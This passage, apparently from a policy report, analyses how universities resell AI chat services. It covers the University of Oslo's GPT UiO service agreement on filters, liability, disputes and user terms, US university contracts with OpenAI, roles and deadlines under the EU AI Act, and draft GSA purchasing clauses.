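Filter settings raise the same problem. In Microsoft's cloud, the institution that runs a service can adjust the filters that block harmful requests and answers. Oslo's developers found this easy, according to Microsoft's *University of Oslo builds GPT-based chat for higher education in 9 weeks* (2025). Oslo removed many of its filters, along with a one-minute quarantine for users who triggered one. The university said it chose its improvements mostly based on requests from users at universities and colleges across the country. Those institutions were the parties to the agreement, but it gave them no vote on the filters and no right to ask for stricter ones.

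### When the model itself is at fault

Under clause 4.4.5, when third-party software has a fault, Oslo only has to report it to the software's producer, ask for priority, keep the customer informed and make the corrected version available once the producer has fixed it. The customer has no other remedy for such a fault, so it can't withhold payment, claim damages or cancel the contract for breach. It can still end the contract without giving a reason, with one month's notice.

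Clause 4.4.5 makes sense for a bug in a database program. A language model that regularly gives dangerous medical advice is harder to fix, because the developer may need months to train a better version and may not agree that there is a fault. In the meantime, Oslo could withdraw the model, add a filter or warn users. Any of these would protect people sooner than a corrected version would, but the clause requires none of them.

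It is also unclear when the clause applies. Under clause 1.2, Oslo is as responsible for its subcontractors' work as for its own, and the agreement lists Microsoft as a subcontractor. A customer could therefore describe a harmful answer as bad work by a subcontractor, while Oslo would call it a fault in third-party software. Oslo would probably win, because clause 4.4.5 is more specific. Its case would be weaker if the answer got through because Oslo had chosen to remove a filter.

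### What a customer could recover

At 2023 prices, excluding VAT, a college with 8,000 users and its own Microsoft contract pays Oslo NOK 50,000 a year for the basic service and NOK 30,000 a year for the connection to Azure. Clause 4.4.4 caps each party's total liability during the contract period at one year's fees, which for this college is NOK 80,000, or NOK 10 per user. The contract runs until one side ends it. Read literally, the clause would allow a college that had paid NOK 400,000 over five years to recover only NOK 80,000 for all its claims together.

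Many claims would fail before the cap applied, because in clause 1.3 Oslo disclaims responsibility for any loss that results from use of the service. This includes indirect losses, losses to third parties and losses from missing data or viruses. Suppose an adviser at the college relies on a wrong answer from the service about an application deadline, and the applicant wins NOK 300,000 from the college. The college can't recover any of that from Oslo, because the loss came from using the service.

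The result is less certain if Oslo breaches one of its own duties. Suppose it carelessly shows one college's conversations to users at another, and the first college spends NOK 500,000 investigating the leak and informing the people affected. Oslo has broken its promise to keep the data separate, so the college should be able to claim up to NOK 80,000. Oslo could reply that this too is a loss from using the service, which would reduce the claim to nothing.

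The better reading is that clause 1.3 covers what people do with the model's answers and the cap covers Oslo's own failures. Clause 4.4.4 begins by leaving liability to general Norwegian law, which would be pointless if clause 1.3 had already excluded every claim. But the college would have to argue this in a dispute, and one more sentence in the contract would have settled the question.

The cap also protects the college. If misuse by the college's users cost Oslo NOK 500,000, Oslo could recover at most NOK 80,000 from the college and would have to pay the rest itself. That would be dangerous for a reseller that buys on Anthropic's ordinary terms, which put no cap on the reseller's promise to cover Anthropic's losses.

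The agreement also leaves a gap in coverage for copyright claims. Clause 1.3 excludes responsibility for legal defects in third-party software, for example if a publisher claims that a model infringes its rights. Any indemnity from the developer or cloud host protects the account holder. When Oslo is the account holder, the agreement does not extend that protection to the college.

These limits don't bind an outsider who sues Oslo directly, because that person never agreed to them. They only determine how the two institutions share the cost.

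### Who settles disputes

The parties must first try to settle a dispute through negotiation or mediation. If that fails, Norway's Ministry of Education and Research makes a binding decision. The agreement lists two alternatives to the ministry, the courts (or arbitration) and the university director at Oslo, but the standard version uses the ministry.

This is a sensible way to keep two state universities out of court. It suits other buyers less well, because Oslo also offers GPT UiO to non-commercial institutions outside higher education, and the ministry is responsible for Oslo's sector but not for theirs. The agreement also sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for temporary measures, so a college that Oslo wrongly cut off just before exams might not get its access back in time.

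### Oslo's Microsoft contract or the customer's own

Who is responsible to Microsoft depends on whether the customer uses Oslo's Microsoft contract or its own. In the table, we use the same college and assume that its use of the models costs NOK 150,000 a year.

| | Through Oslo's Microsoft contract | Through the college's own Microsoft contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts Microsoft's terms | Oslo | The college, which must also apply for access |
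| Who is responsible to Microsoft for misuse | Oslo, which can then turn to the college | The college |
| Who loses the models if Microsoft suspends the account | Potentially every customer that uses Oslo's account | Only the college |
| Who sets the content filters | Oslo | Unclear: the college holds the account, but Oslo maintains the connection |
| What the college pays Oslo each year | NOK 200,000, including the models | NOK 80,000 |
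| Cap on damages | NOK 200,000 | NOK 80,000 |

A college that brings its own contract therefore takes on more responsibility and can recover less from Oslo, because its payments for the models go to Microsoft and don't count towards Oslo's cap. In return, other institutions' misuse can't make it lose access to the models, and it can speak to Microsoft directly. Oslo also recommends this set-up to customers that want better availability.

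This arrangement works only if the college has staff who can manage an Azure account. Microsoft will send misuse warnings to the college, but Oslo runs the website and keeps the conversations, so the college and Oslo need each other's help to find the user. The agreement requires only reasonable cooperation with the customer's other suppliers. The sentence on conflicts between Oslo's terms and Microsoft's does not help either. The Norwegian is garbled but seems to mean that Oslo's terms do not override Microsoft's.

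NTNU has gone further than either option. Of the six models listed for GPT NTNU in 2026, five run on NTNU's own computers, including models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI and the French company Mistral. Only GPT-5.1 runs in Microsoft's cloud. All conversations are stored on a server at Oslo. No cloud host can monitor use of the five local models or suspend an account, so the two universities have to do this themselves. The standard agreement does not cover such a set-up. Clause 7.2 puts the risk for hardware and programs on whichever party controls them, which would make NTNU responsible for the models and Oslo for its server, but it does not specify who should look for misuse.

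### What the users agree to

The University of Oslo's terms of use allow people to use GPT UiO only for purposes connected with the university or their own institution, and not for general content production. Users may not let it make decisions without human supervision if those decisions seriously affect people, and they may not enter export-controlled data without permission. The terms also forbid eleven kinds of content, including child sexual abuse, human trafficking, terrorism, hate speech, harassment and fraud.

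The list closely resembles the one in Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, an older set of rules for institutions that build on OpenAI's models in Azure. Oslo left out some of Microsoft's categories, such as intimate content without the consent of the person shown. In 2025 Microsoft adopted a broader code for all its AI services. Customers must follow the current version, so a list copied in 2023 gradually becomes incomplete.

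Microsoft's code matters most to Oslo because Oslo buys from Microsoft. But OpenAI is the developer, and its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, show which uses it considers dangerous and go well beyond Oslo's list.

| Use | University of Oslo, end-user terms | Microsoft, 2025 code | OpenAI, 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Not named | Not named | Forbidden |
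| Getting around the model's safeguards | Not named | Not named | Forbidden |
| Intimate content without consent | Not named | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Inferring people's emotions | Not named | Forbidden | Forbidden at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Academic dishonesty | Users may not pass off the model's text as human | Users may not mislead others about whether AI made the content | Forbidden |
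| Political campaigning | Not named | Not named | Forbidden |
| Training rival models on the answers | Not named | Not named | Forbidden |
| Chatbots that users build | Not named | Forbidden without oversight | Not named |
| Serious decisions about people | Human supervision required | Human oversight required | Human review required |

Oslo also has a general ban on illegal or harmful actions, which would cover a student who tried to build a bomb but would not clearly cover one who tested ways around the safeguards just to see whether they worked. OpenAI forbids that too, and a supplier might well notice it and complain. Oslo would then have to discipline a student for something its own terms don't name.

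The row on chatbots is the most urgent for Oslo, because GPT UiO now lets users build and share them. Microsoft's code forbids customers to offer this feature without oversight. NTNU warns its users to be careful with shared assistants, since one person's error can affect many others. That is good advice, but it isn't oversight, which requires someone who can inspect and remove an assistant.

Some of Oslo's bans are too broad for a university. Users may not use the service for content that "describes, contains, or promotes violence". Read literally, this forbids a history student to summarise a battle. Oslo removed filters because researchers need to work on offensive topics, yet its terms still forbid some of that work. This could also harm customers, because a college is responsible for its users' compliance and clause 4.4.1 of the service agreement allows Oslo to withhold the service from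 a customer in breach. The clause does not require Oslo to block the individual user first or to respond proportionately.

Users who discover misuse must report it to Oslo immediately. The terms do not require them to tell their own institution, and neither the terms nor the agreement requires Oslo to pass the report on. The college may therefore be the last to learn about conduct it is responsible for. The college, in turn, must notify Oslo of anything that could affect the performance of the contract. That could include serious misuse, but the agreement's only example is an expected delay.

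Confidentiality is another obstacle. Under clause 1.6.1, neither party may disclose what it learns through the contract unless the other consents or the law requires it. For public bodies, this duty goes no further than Norway's Public Administration Act or similar rules for their sector. Oslo would still have to check those rules before warning its other customers about an incident at one college.

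Oslo can suspend users, and it can exclude them immediately for obvious or deliberate misuse. It must notify users when it changes the terms, but it isn't expressly required to notify the institutions that have to enforce them. A customer institution can fill some of these gaps with its own rules. Students at NTNU accept the university's version of the terms and must also follow its IT regulations. According to NTNU, its policy on generative AI also has sections on unacceptable use, compliance and responsibilities.

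### Contracts for a whole university system or sector

In the United States, a central office or purchasing organisation often signs one contract for many campuses, but this is not always resale. For example, California State University (CSU) bought ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, for all its campuses. Because the campuses belong to the same legal body, the central office has no contract with them, so internal rules have to divide the work between the office and each campus.

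CSU's chief procurement officer signed the first contract in January 2025 on behalf of the trustees. It covered 40,000 users for the first six months and 500,000 for the following year, at a total price of $16.92 million. DeHoyos's *A dirty secret in disguise*, a critical opinion piece in the student newspaper at CSU's Chico campus, reports that under the contract OpenAI does not train its models on CSU's data and CSU owns the models' answers. These two terms protect the university's data and rights, but they do not determine who deals with a student who misuses the service.

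After California State University (CSU) struck a deal with OpenAI, its campuses had to introduce the product. At Chico State, the IT division announced the start date and information sessions for students and staff. Students and faculty elsewhere in the system had not expected the deal and had to work out for themselves how to use AI ethically, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*. Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* reports that CSU has since renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year, covering more than 470,000 students and 63,000 employees. Opponents had petitioned against renewal. A CSU representative said the petition did not reflect overall opinion and pointed to the university's survey, in which majorities of students and faculty reported a positive effect on their learning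 and work, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). Campus IT offices cannot use the petition or the survey to decide how to handle a report of misuse.

The University of California announced a similar agreement with OpenAI on 19 November 2026. It costs $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), and covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff on ten campuses, according to Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The contract runs for one year from 1 December. Until then, campuses that wanted ChatGPT Edu bought their own licences under an arrangement dating from 2024.

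Campuses that bought their own licences knew they were the customer, but central purchasing makes it less obvious who the customer is, and common rules may not be ready in time. *CSU went all-in on AI* (Farzan, 2026) reported that the university still had no mandatory system-wide AI protocols in September. Faculty leaders asked for a delay because they thought the consultation was too short. The university could have used that delay to decide which office receives OpenAI's warnings and which can suspend a user.

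Price can also affect liability. The University of California pays about $2 per person a year, while CSU pays about $24. If both contracts limit damages to the past year's fees, as OpenAI's terms for US government buyers do, the University of California could recover at most $1.2 million and CSU $13 million, although the two systems cover similar numbers of people. A university that negotiates a low price should ask for a damages cap that does not fall with the price.

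Purchasing cooperatives add a commercial reseller. E&I, which buys on behalf of member institutions, has a contract with DLT Solutions for generative AI on Amazon's cloud. The contract runs from 2026 to 2030 and is open to schools, universities and healthcare organisations. Members order from DLT and manage their own users, while Amazon runs the platform. In its public summary, E&I describes products, services and savings and promises support for "responsible AI adoption", but mentions no duties on misuse or incidents. The full contract may include such duties, and members should check for them before ordering.

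Internet2 advertises the Portkey gateway as vetted for security, but that vetting doesn't establish whom a university should call when someone steals a key. The controls also depend on how each university sets up its gateway. Internet2 says the evaluation of Claude is still under way, so participating members can still negotiate a clause on incidents. That would be much easier than having each university ask Anthropic for one later.

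### Clauses that a sound agreement needs

A reseller can keep most of Oslo's agreement and close the gaps with the clauses below. Some of these clauses will cost money, because the reseller has to employ people to respond to reports and review settings.

1. The agreement should name every supplier whose usage policy applies and require the customer to bind its users to these policies. The reseller should forward changes to the customer within a fixed number of days. Oslo's terms do not name weapons or attempts to get around safeguards, and Oslo need only notify users when it changes them.

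2. Bans on violent or sexual content need an exception for research and teaching, within the suppliers' limits, and a named office that approves sensitive projects. Otherwise a college can be in breach because its historians are doing their job.

3. An annex should record the filter settings. The reseller should give notice before it loosens them and let each customer choose stricter ones. Under Oslo's agreement, a customer has no say in either.

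4. Customers should be able to keep new functions switched off until they have assessed them. If users can build chatbots, the agreement should also say who inspects and removes them. File upload and AI assistants came to GPT UiO after Oslo wrote its agreement.

5. For each technical set-up, the parties should write down who holds the supplier account, who receives warnings and who identifies the user. This matters most when the customer has its own Microsoft contract, because then neither party has all the information.

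6. Each party should name a contact who can act on misuse and harmful answers, and each should have to inform the other within a set time. Oslo's users report only to Oslo, and its customers get no support line. The confidentiality clause should expressly allow the parties to warn suppliers, other customers and authorities.

7. The reseller should block the user responsible before it restricts the whole institution, unless that would not stop the harm. Clause 4.4.1 of Oslo's agreement has no such order.

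8. If a model behaves dangerously, the reseller should have to restrict or withdraw it while the developer works on a correction, and offer another model if it can. Oslo only has to report the fault and wait.

9. The liability clause should separate losses from the model's answers from losses that the reseller causes itself, such as a data leak. The second kind needs a cap that reflects the possible harm, since NOK 80,000 would not pay for a serious investigation. The same clause should pass on any copyright protection from the suppliers, as far as their terms allow, and settle how much the customer pays if its users' misuse leads a supplier to make a claim.

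10. A reseller should tell its customers immediately if a supplier gives notice or threatens to suspend the account. When a customer leaves, the reseller should keep the records of any open misuse case until the parties have closed it. Oslo promises to help transfer data, licences and user lists, but the agreement does not mention such records.

11. Someone should be able to order temporary access within days, while the full dispute continues. Customers outside the education ministry's sector should be able to choose a court or an arbitrator instead.

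12. A university system that buys centrally should publish a short document that assigns these tasks to the central office and the campuses. It should do so before the service starts, because a campus has no contract with the central office that it could consult later.

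## Working out each party's role under the EU AI Act

A reseller and its customers can divide most tasks by contract, but the EU's AI Act also gives each of them legal duties. Those duties depend mainly on what an institution does with the technology, whatever role its contract gives it. For example, a university that considers itself Microsoft's customer can be the provider of an AI system under the Act.

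The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments postponed the strictest rules but did not change the definitions of the main roles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's current wording with the changes marked.

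Norway is not an EU member, so the Act binds the University of Oslo and Sikt in Norway only as far as Norway has adopted it into its own law. But Article 2 covers providers outside the EU that put a system on the EU market. If Finnish schools start using Sikt AI, as Sikt and CSC plan, Sikt will probably have to comply with the Act directly. GWDG is in Germany, so the Act already applies to it.

### How the Act defines the roles

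The roles depend on the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a general-purpose AI model, meaning it can perform a wide range of tasks and others can build it into their own products. ChatGPT is an AI system because OpenAI has turned a model into something people can use. GPT UiO is a different system that runs on OpenAI's models.

| Role | Definition in Article 3 | What an institution should ask |
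|---|---|---|
| Provider of an AI system | Develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free | Did we build or commission this system, and is our name on it? |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name | Did we train the model, or change it so much that it is effectively a new one? |
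| Distributor | Makes a system available on the EU market without being its provider or importer | Do we pass on somebody else's system? |
| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Do our people use the system in their work for us? |

An institution can have several roles at once. Oslo is a deployer of GPT UiO because it uses the system, and may also be its provider because it supplies it to others. A separate role, importer, applies to whoever in the EU first places a system on the market there under a non-EU company's name. This role rarely matters for products that OpenAI or Anthropic already sell in the EU themselves.

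"Making available" means supply in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A public body that only shares costs with its partners could argue that this is not commercial and that it is therefore not a distributor. That argument would be harder for GWDG, which regularly invoices other organisations, than for a state-funded shared service. It does not help a provider much, because an institution also becomes a provider by "putting into service" a system it has developed. This includes supplying the system to its first users or using it itself, and the definition does not mention commercial activity.

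The research exemption does not cover a general chat service, because Article 2(6) exempts only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that many people find the exemption unclear and that the Commission has had requests for better guidance on it.

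### Passing on a product unchanged

When an institute orders Claude Enterprise through GWDG, Anthropic is the provider, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The institute is the deployer. GWDG is a distributor if its sales count as commercial.

Distributors have few duties under the Act unless the system is high-risk, a category that covers uses such as exam grading and recruitment. Article 24 requires distributors of high-risk systems to check that the provider has completed the required paperwork, to withhold a system they have reason to think does not comply, and to warn the provider about risks. For an ordinary chat product, GWDG has none of these duties. As a distributor, it also doesn't have to train staff, since the Act's training rule covers only providers and deployers.

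The keys that GWDG issues for Microsoft Foundry are harder to classify because they give access to a model, whereas a distributor supplies an AI system. With Claude Code, the system is Anthropic's program on the user's computer, and GWDG supplies only the connection to the model behind it. Read literally, the definitions contain no role for a reseller of bare model access. However, a regulator might argue that a hosted model with filters and a programming interface is already a system, which would make GWDG a distributor.

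The programmer's employer can end up with more duties than GWDG. If an institute uses its key to build a chatbot that advises doctoral students, and puts it online under its own name, the institute is the chatbot's provider.

### Offering a chat service under the institution's own name

Oslo meets each part of the provider definition for GPT UiO, because it built the service, named it and supplies it to others. It is also a "downstream provider", which Article 3(68) defines as the provider of a system that integrates a model, even if another organisation supplies the model by contract. Oslo's low charges do not change its status.

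Oslo would have a weak argument if it claimed that GPT UiO is only an interface to Microsoft's service, because the university also chose the filters, stores the conversations and lets users build their own assistants. The argument is stronger for a university that only puts its logo on a finished chat service. Under Article 25(1)(a), anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system becomes its provider, unless the contracts allocate the duties otherwise. The Act has no such rule for other systems, which suggests that adding a logo is not enough to become their provider.

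Some institutions fall between these two cases because they had help. NTNU is the provider of GPT NTNU because it helped develop the service and put its own name on it, even though part of the service runs on Oslo's servers. If an institution offers GWDG's Chat AI through its own chat window, its role depends on whether it built or commissioned that window or only changed its appearance.

None of this makes Oslo the provider of the GPT models. To become one, it would have to modify a model, for example by training it further on university texts. Even then, under Commission guidelines from July 2025, it would count as a provider only if the change significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. Institutions that modify models purely for internal use have some protection, but a reseller can't rely on it once other institutions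 use the modified model.

The provider role also gives Oslo an advantage, because Article 53 requires OpenAI to give documentation on a model's capabilities and limitations to anyone who intends to build it into an AI system. A college that just uses GPT UiO cannot claim this documentation from OpenAI, and neither can GWDG for keys it only passes on. NTNU may not get such documentation for some of the models it runs itself, because openly licensed models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

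### A customer that grades exams or selects applicants

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding on admission to education, evaluating what students have learned, and filtering or ranking job applicants. Suppose a college buys GPT UiO and uses it to grade exams. Whether GPT UiO was already high-risk before that determines which institution has the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

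A system's classification depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user sets the intended purpose by choosing the specific use. On this view, the college would take on provider duties when it started using the tool for grading.

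The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) can lead to the opposite result. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. The system would then be high-risk from the start, so Oslo would be its provider and the college only a deployer. Banning those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising encouraged them. The law firm Slaughter and May draws the same warning from the draft in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*.

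Oslo's current terms would serve it badly under the Commission's interpretation. They forbid users from letting the service make serious decisions about people without human supervision, which implies that supervised decisions are allowed. Anthropic's usage policy has the same weakness because it permits exam grading and applicant ranking if a qualified person reviews the result.

The Commission's reading protects students better, because it gives the duties to the party that knows more about the system. But it would make nearly every unrestricted chat service high-risk. That is hard to reconcile with Article 25(1)(c), which covers general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until somebody changes their purpose. If the Commission is right, Article 25(1)(c) would apply mainly to systems whose providers had clearly excluded high-risk uses. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and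 only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

If GPT UiO was not already high-risk, the next question is whether the college has changed its intended purpose, which it can do without altering any software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose. A college that built a grading assistant in GPT UiO and told its examiners to use it would be in much the same position.

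Schnurr finds other cases unclear, such as when human resources staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates but rank them by hand, or when teachers have it draft exam questions and sample solutions but grade the answers themselves. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Even for a listed use, Article 6(3) allows a provider to classify a system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The provider must then register the system, and an authority can overrule the classification.

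Roles are harder to assign when a lecturer pastes in exam answers and asks for grades without telling anyone. The use clearly falls under Annex III, but the college never decided on it. Schnurr wants the Commission to address uses that develop through staff's everyday habits. Until it does, a college should have a written rule that either forbids such grading or names the office that must approve it. AI agents make this even harder, because an agent with access to a university's files might start comparing applicants as part of a broader task that nobody connected with admissions. Article 25(1)(c) fits such cases poorly because it depends on someone having chosen the new purpose.

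If the college becomes the provider, Oslo is no longer the provider of that grading system but remains the provider of GPT UiO for everyone else. The college must then manage the system's risks, document how it works, show that it is accurate and robust, design human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It can't do this alone, because it knows little about how OpenAI trained the model or how Oslo set the filters.

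Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help anyone who turns its system into a high-risk one. As amended, it lists this help as technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. Oslo therefore has two reasons to clearly ban exam grading in its terms and sales materials. The ban would make GPT UiO less likely to be high-risk from the start, and Oslo would not have to help a college that graded exams anyway.

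The college might still have a claim under Article 25(4), which contains no similar exception. It requires a high-risk provider and the suppliers of its systems, models and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Schnurr says it is unclear whether a supplier that has banned high-risk uses can still owe help under this rule. A college should get the written agreement before the first exam, because it may lose a later dispute over whether the supplier has to help.

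The roles are simpler if Oslo itself adds a grading function and offers it to customers. Oslo is then the provider of the high-risk system because it set the purpose, and the college is the deployer.

### Duties on 6 December 2026

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A college that grades exams with GPT UiO therefore does not yet have the high-risk duties, whichever reading of Article 25 is right.

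| Duty | Who has it | On 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning to use AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Applies |
| Avoid forbidden practices (Article 5) | Whoever supplies or uses the system | Applies; two bans are new since 2 December |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | System provider | Applies |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50(2)) | System provider | Applies; since 2 December also to systems that were on the market before August |
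| Disclose deepfakes and some published texts (Article 50(4)) | Deployer | Applies |
| Document models and inform system providers (Article 53) | Model provider | Applies; models from before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Check high-risk systems before supplying them (Article 24) | Distributor | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Arrange human oversight and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
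| Meet the high-risk requirements, including after a change of purpose (Articles 16 and 25) | Provider of a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

Providers and deployers now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, a weaker duty than the earlier one to ensure a sufficient level of it as best they could. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Oslo and its customers each have this duty towards their own staff, so a college can't assume that Oslo's help pages are enough.

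The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Several can apply to one service and involve different parties, as another DLA Piper note (2026) explains. For GPT UiO, Oslo must design the service so that users know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. A college that uses it to write a public notice on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

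Marking output as AI-generated is the most demanding of these duties for a reseller with its own chat service. The duty covers text as well as images. Older services had until 2 December to comply, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A service like GPT UiO, launched in 2023, has therefore had to mark its output for only a few days, if the Act applies to it. If the developer's model does not mark its text, the reseller has to add the marking itself or show that doing so is not technically feasible.

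The new bans cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break them unintentionally if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A university that offers image generation under its own name should therefore not loosen its filters as freely as Oslo did for chat.

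Colleges that plan to use AI for grading or admissions have a year to prepare. Article 26 will require them to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to inform the applicants or students concerned. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. GPT UiO stores conversations on Oslo's servers, so the service agreement should specify who keeps the logs and how the college can see them. Public bodies must also register their use of the system, check that the provider has registered it, and assess its impact on fundamental rights. Serious incidents bring separate reporting duties. According to the European Commission's draft, most high-risk systems in use before the rules start need to comply only after a significant design change, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

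### What the Commission can enforce, and against whom

According to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026. Its powers include fines on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Commission can't use these powers against GWDG for reselling access to a model, because GWDG did not develop the model.

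National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office, whose enforcement role the Omnibus expanded, supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. The ChatGPT service that a university licenses and the chat service it builds itself can therefore come under different authorities, even if both use the same model.

A regulator can fix only some problems by acting on a reseller. A national authority can order a university to label its service properly, but the university can't correct a dangerous flaw in the model. The Commission can enforce the developer's duties. A reseller with its own system can also complain to the AI Office about a model provider that breaks the Act, because Article 89 gives downstream providers that right.

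### Whether duties should follow information and control

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) criticise laws that put the whole burden on the organisation using AI, on the assumption that it knows the risks and can control them. That organisation knows what it is using the model for but may never hear how the model tends to fail. The developer knows about those failures but not how people will use the model. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using AI as the main responsible party and give suppliers duties in proportion to their contribution to the risk, their knowledge and their ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would add to the duties of suppliers like Microsoft.

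A reselling institution is a good test of this argument because it knows its customers but cannot change the model. Oslo still decides which models to offer, how strict the filters are and which functions users get, and it can withdraw a model within hours. By this standard, Oslo should answer for those choices, and OpenAI should answer for the model's training and testing. The Act comes fairly close to this division for GPT UiO, since Oslo has the transparency duties for its own website and OpenAI has to document the model.

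The match between duties and abilities is worse for the college that grades exams. If Article 25 makes it the provider, it must prove the accuracy of a system it did not build and cannot adjust. The college should arguably bear some responsibility, because only it can decide not to use AI for grading and only its examiners can check the result. That supports a duty of human review, but not a duty to document somebody else's model, especially when the supplier has avoided its duty to help by banning use of the model for grading.

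More disclosure would solve only part of this problem. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that duties to share information do not adequately address responsibility spread across many parties, and that agents widen the gaps in what each party knows. If OpenAI told Oslo that a model in an ordinary chat service grades Norwegian essays unreliably, the Act would not clearly require Oslo to tell the colleges. The warning could then stop at Oslo, which does no grading for them.

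One weakness of this argument is that a rule based on actual knowledge and control would reward a reseller for removing its safeguards and selling bare access. GWDG knows which institute holds each of its keys, yet it has few or no duties for them because it supplies so little of the system. It has more duties for its own chat service because it does more there to protect users. Reed and colleagues recognise a similar problem with monitoring, since an organisation that looks carefully for failures collects evidence against itself. A party's duties should therefore depend on what someone in its position could reasonably know and control. GWDG would then have to keep a record of who holds each key and forward any warning about the model, even though it never sees a prompt.

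## How US federal purchasing rules divide the duties

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so an agency that buys a model gets much of its protection from the purchase contract. Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) has required a standard clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, in its new AI contracts. GSA's two published drafts and the final text divide the duties differently between the company that signs with the government and the companies that train and run the model.

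### How agencies buy models through GSA

GSA signs long-term contracts with many suppliers through its Multiple Award Schedule programme, and agencies place orders under those contracts. The supplier that signs, often a commercial reseller such as Carahsoft, is the prime contractor. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA also intended the clause to apply to its other government-wide contracts, including OASIS+, which covers professional services. The clause can therefore also bind a consulting firm that builds a chatbot for an agency.

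GSA is not the seller in these orders, but it does run AI services itself. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that changes its purchasing rules, directs its purchasing staff to take questions first to GSAi, its in-house chatbot. In August 2025 GSA also opened USAi, a platform where other agencies can try models from several developers. USAi was free at launch, which makes it a shared service rather than resale, but GSA is still an intermediary between the agency and the developer, much as Sikt is in Norway.

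### The March draft made the reseller answer for everyone

GSA released its first draft on 6 March 2026, shortly after the government's break with Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) used the term "service provider" for any outside company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system", which would include the developer and the cloud host. The prime contractor was responsible for these companies' compliance with the whole clause, even though they had not signed it.

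Under the draft, a reseller would have had to vouch that companies whose systems it could not inspect were meeting all of these requirements. The draft required service providers to keep government data apart from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. It also required "eyes off" procedures, which let people look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Foreign AI systems and components were banned.

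The draft also barred refusals based on the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies", but explicitly did not require anyone to retrain a model. Refusals learned in training could therefore stay, but a supplier could hardly add a filter to enforce its own usage policy. Jones Walker, a law firm, says the rule is meant to ensure that the government gets what it pays for, regardless of a vendor's commercial or political calculations. The rule also means that an agency could insist on uses that the developer forbids for all its other customers.

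If the clause conflicted with a supplier's commercial terms, the clause prevailed. This applied between the agency and the reseller but could not change the reseller's contract with the developer, so a reseller could owe the agency something the developer had never agreed to provide. The lawyer Stephen Bacon raised this conflict with standard licences, according to PubKGroup's *GSA Rolls Out New Standard AI Clause*. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* notes that GSA had previously tried, for about a decade, to match commercial software terms where the law allowed.

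GSA gave companies two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to all existing and new Schedule contracts in its next update, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). After industry objected, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and delayed the rollout.

### The June revision named four roles

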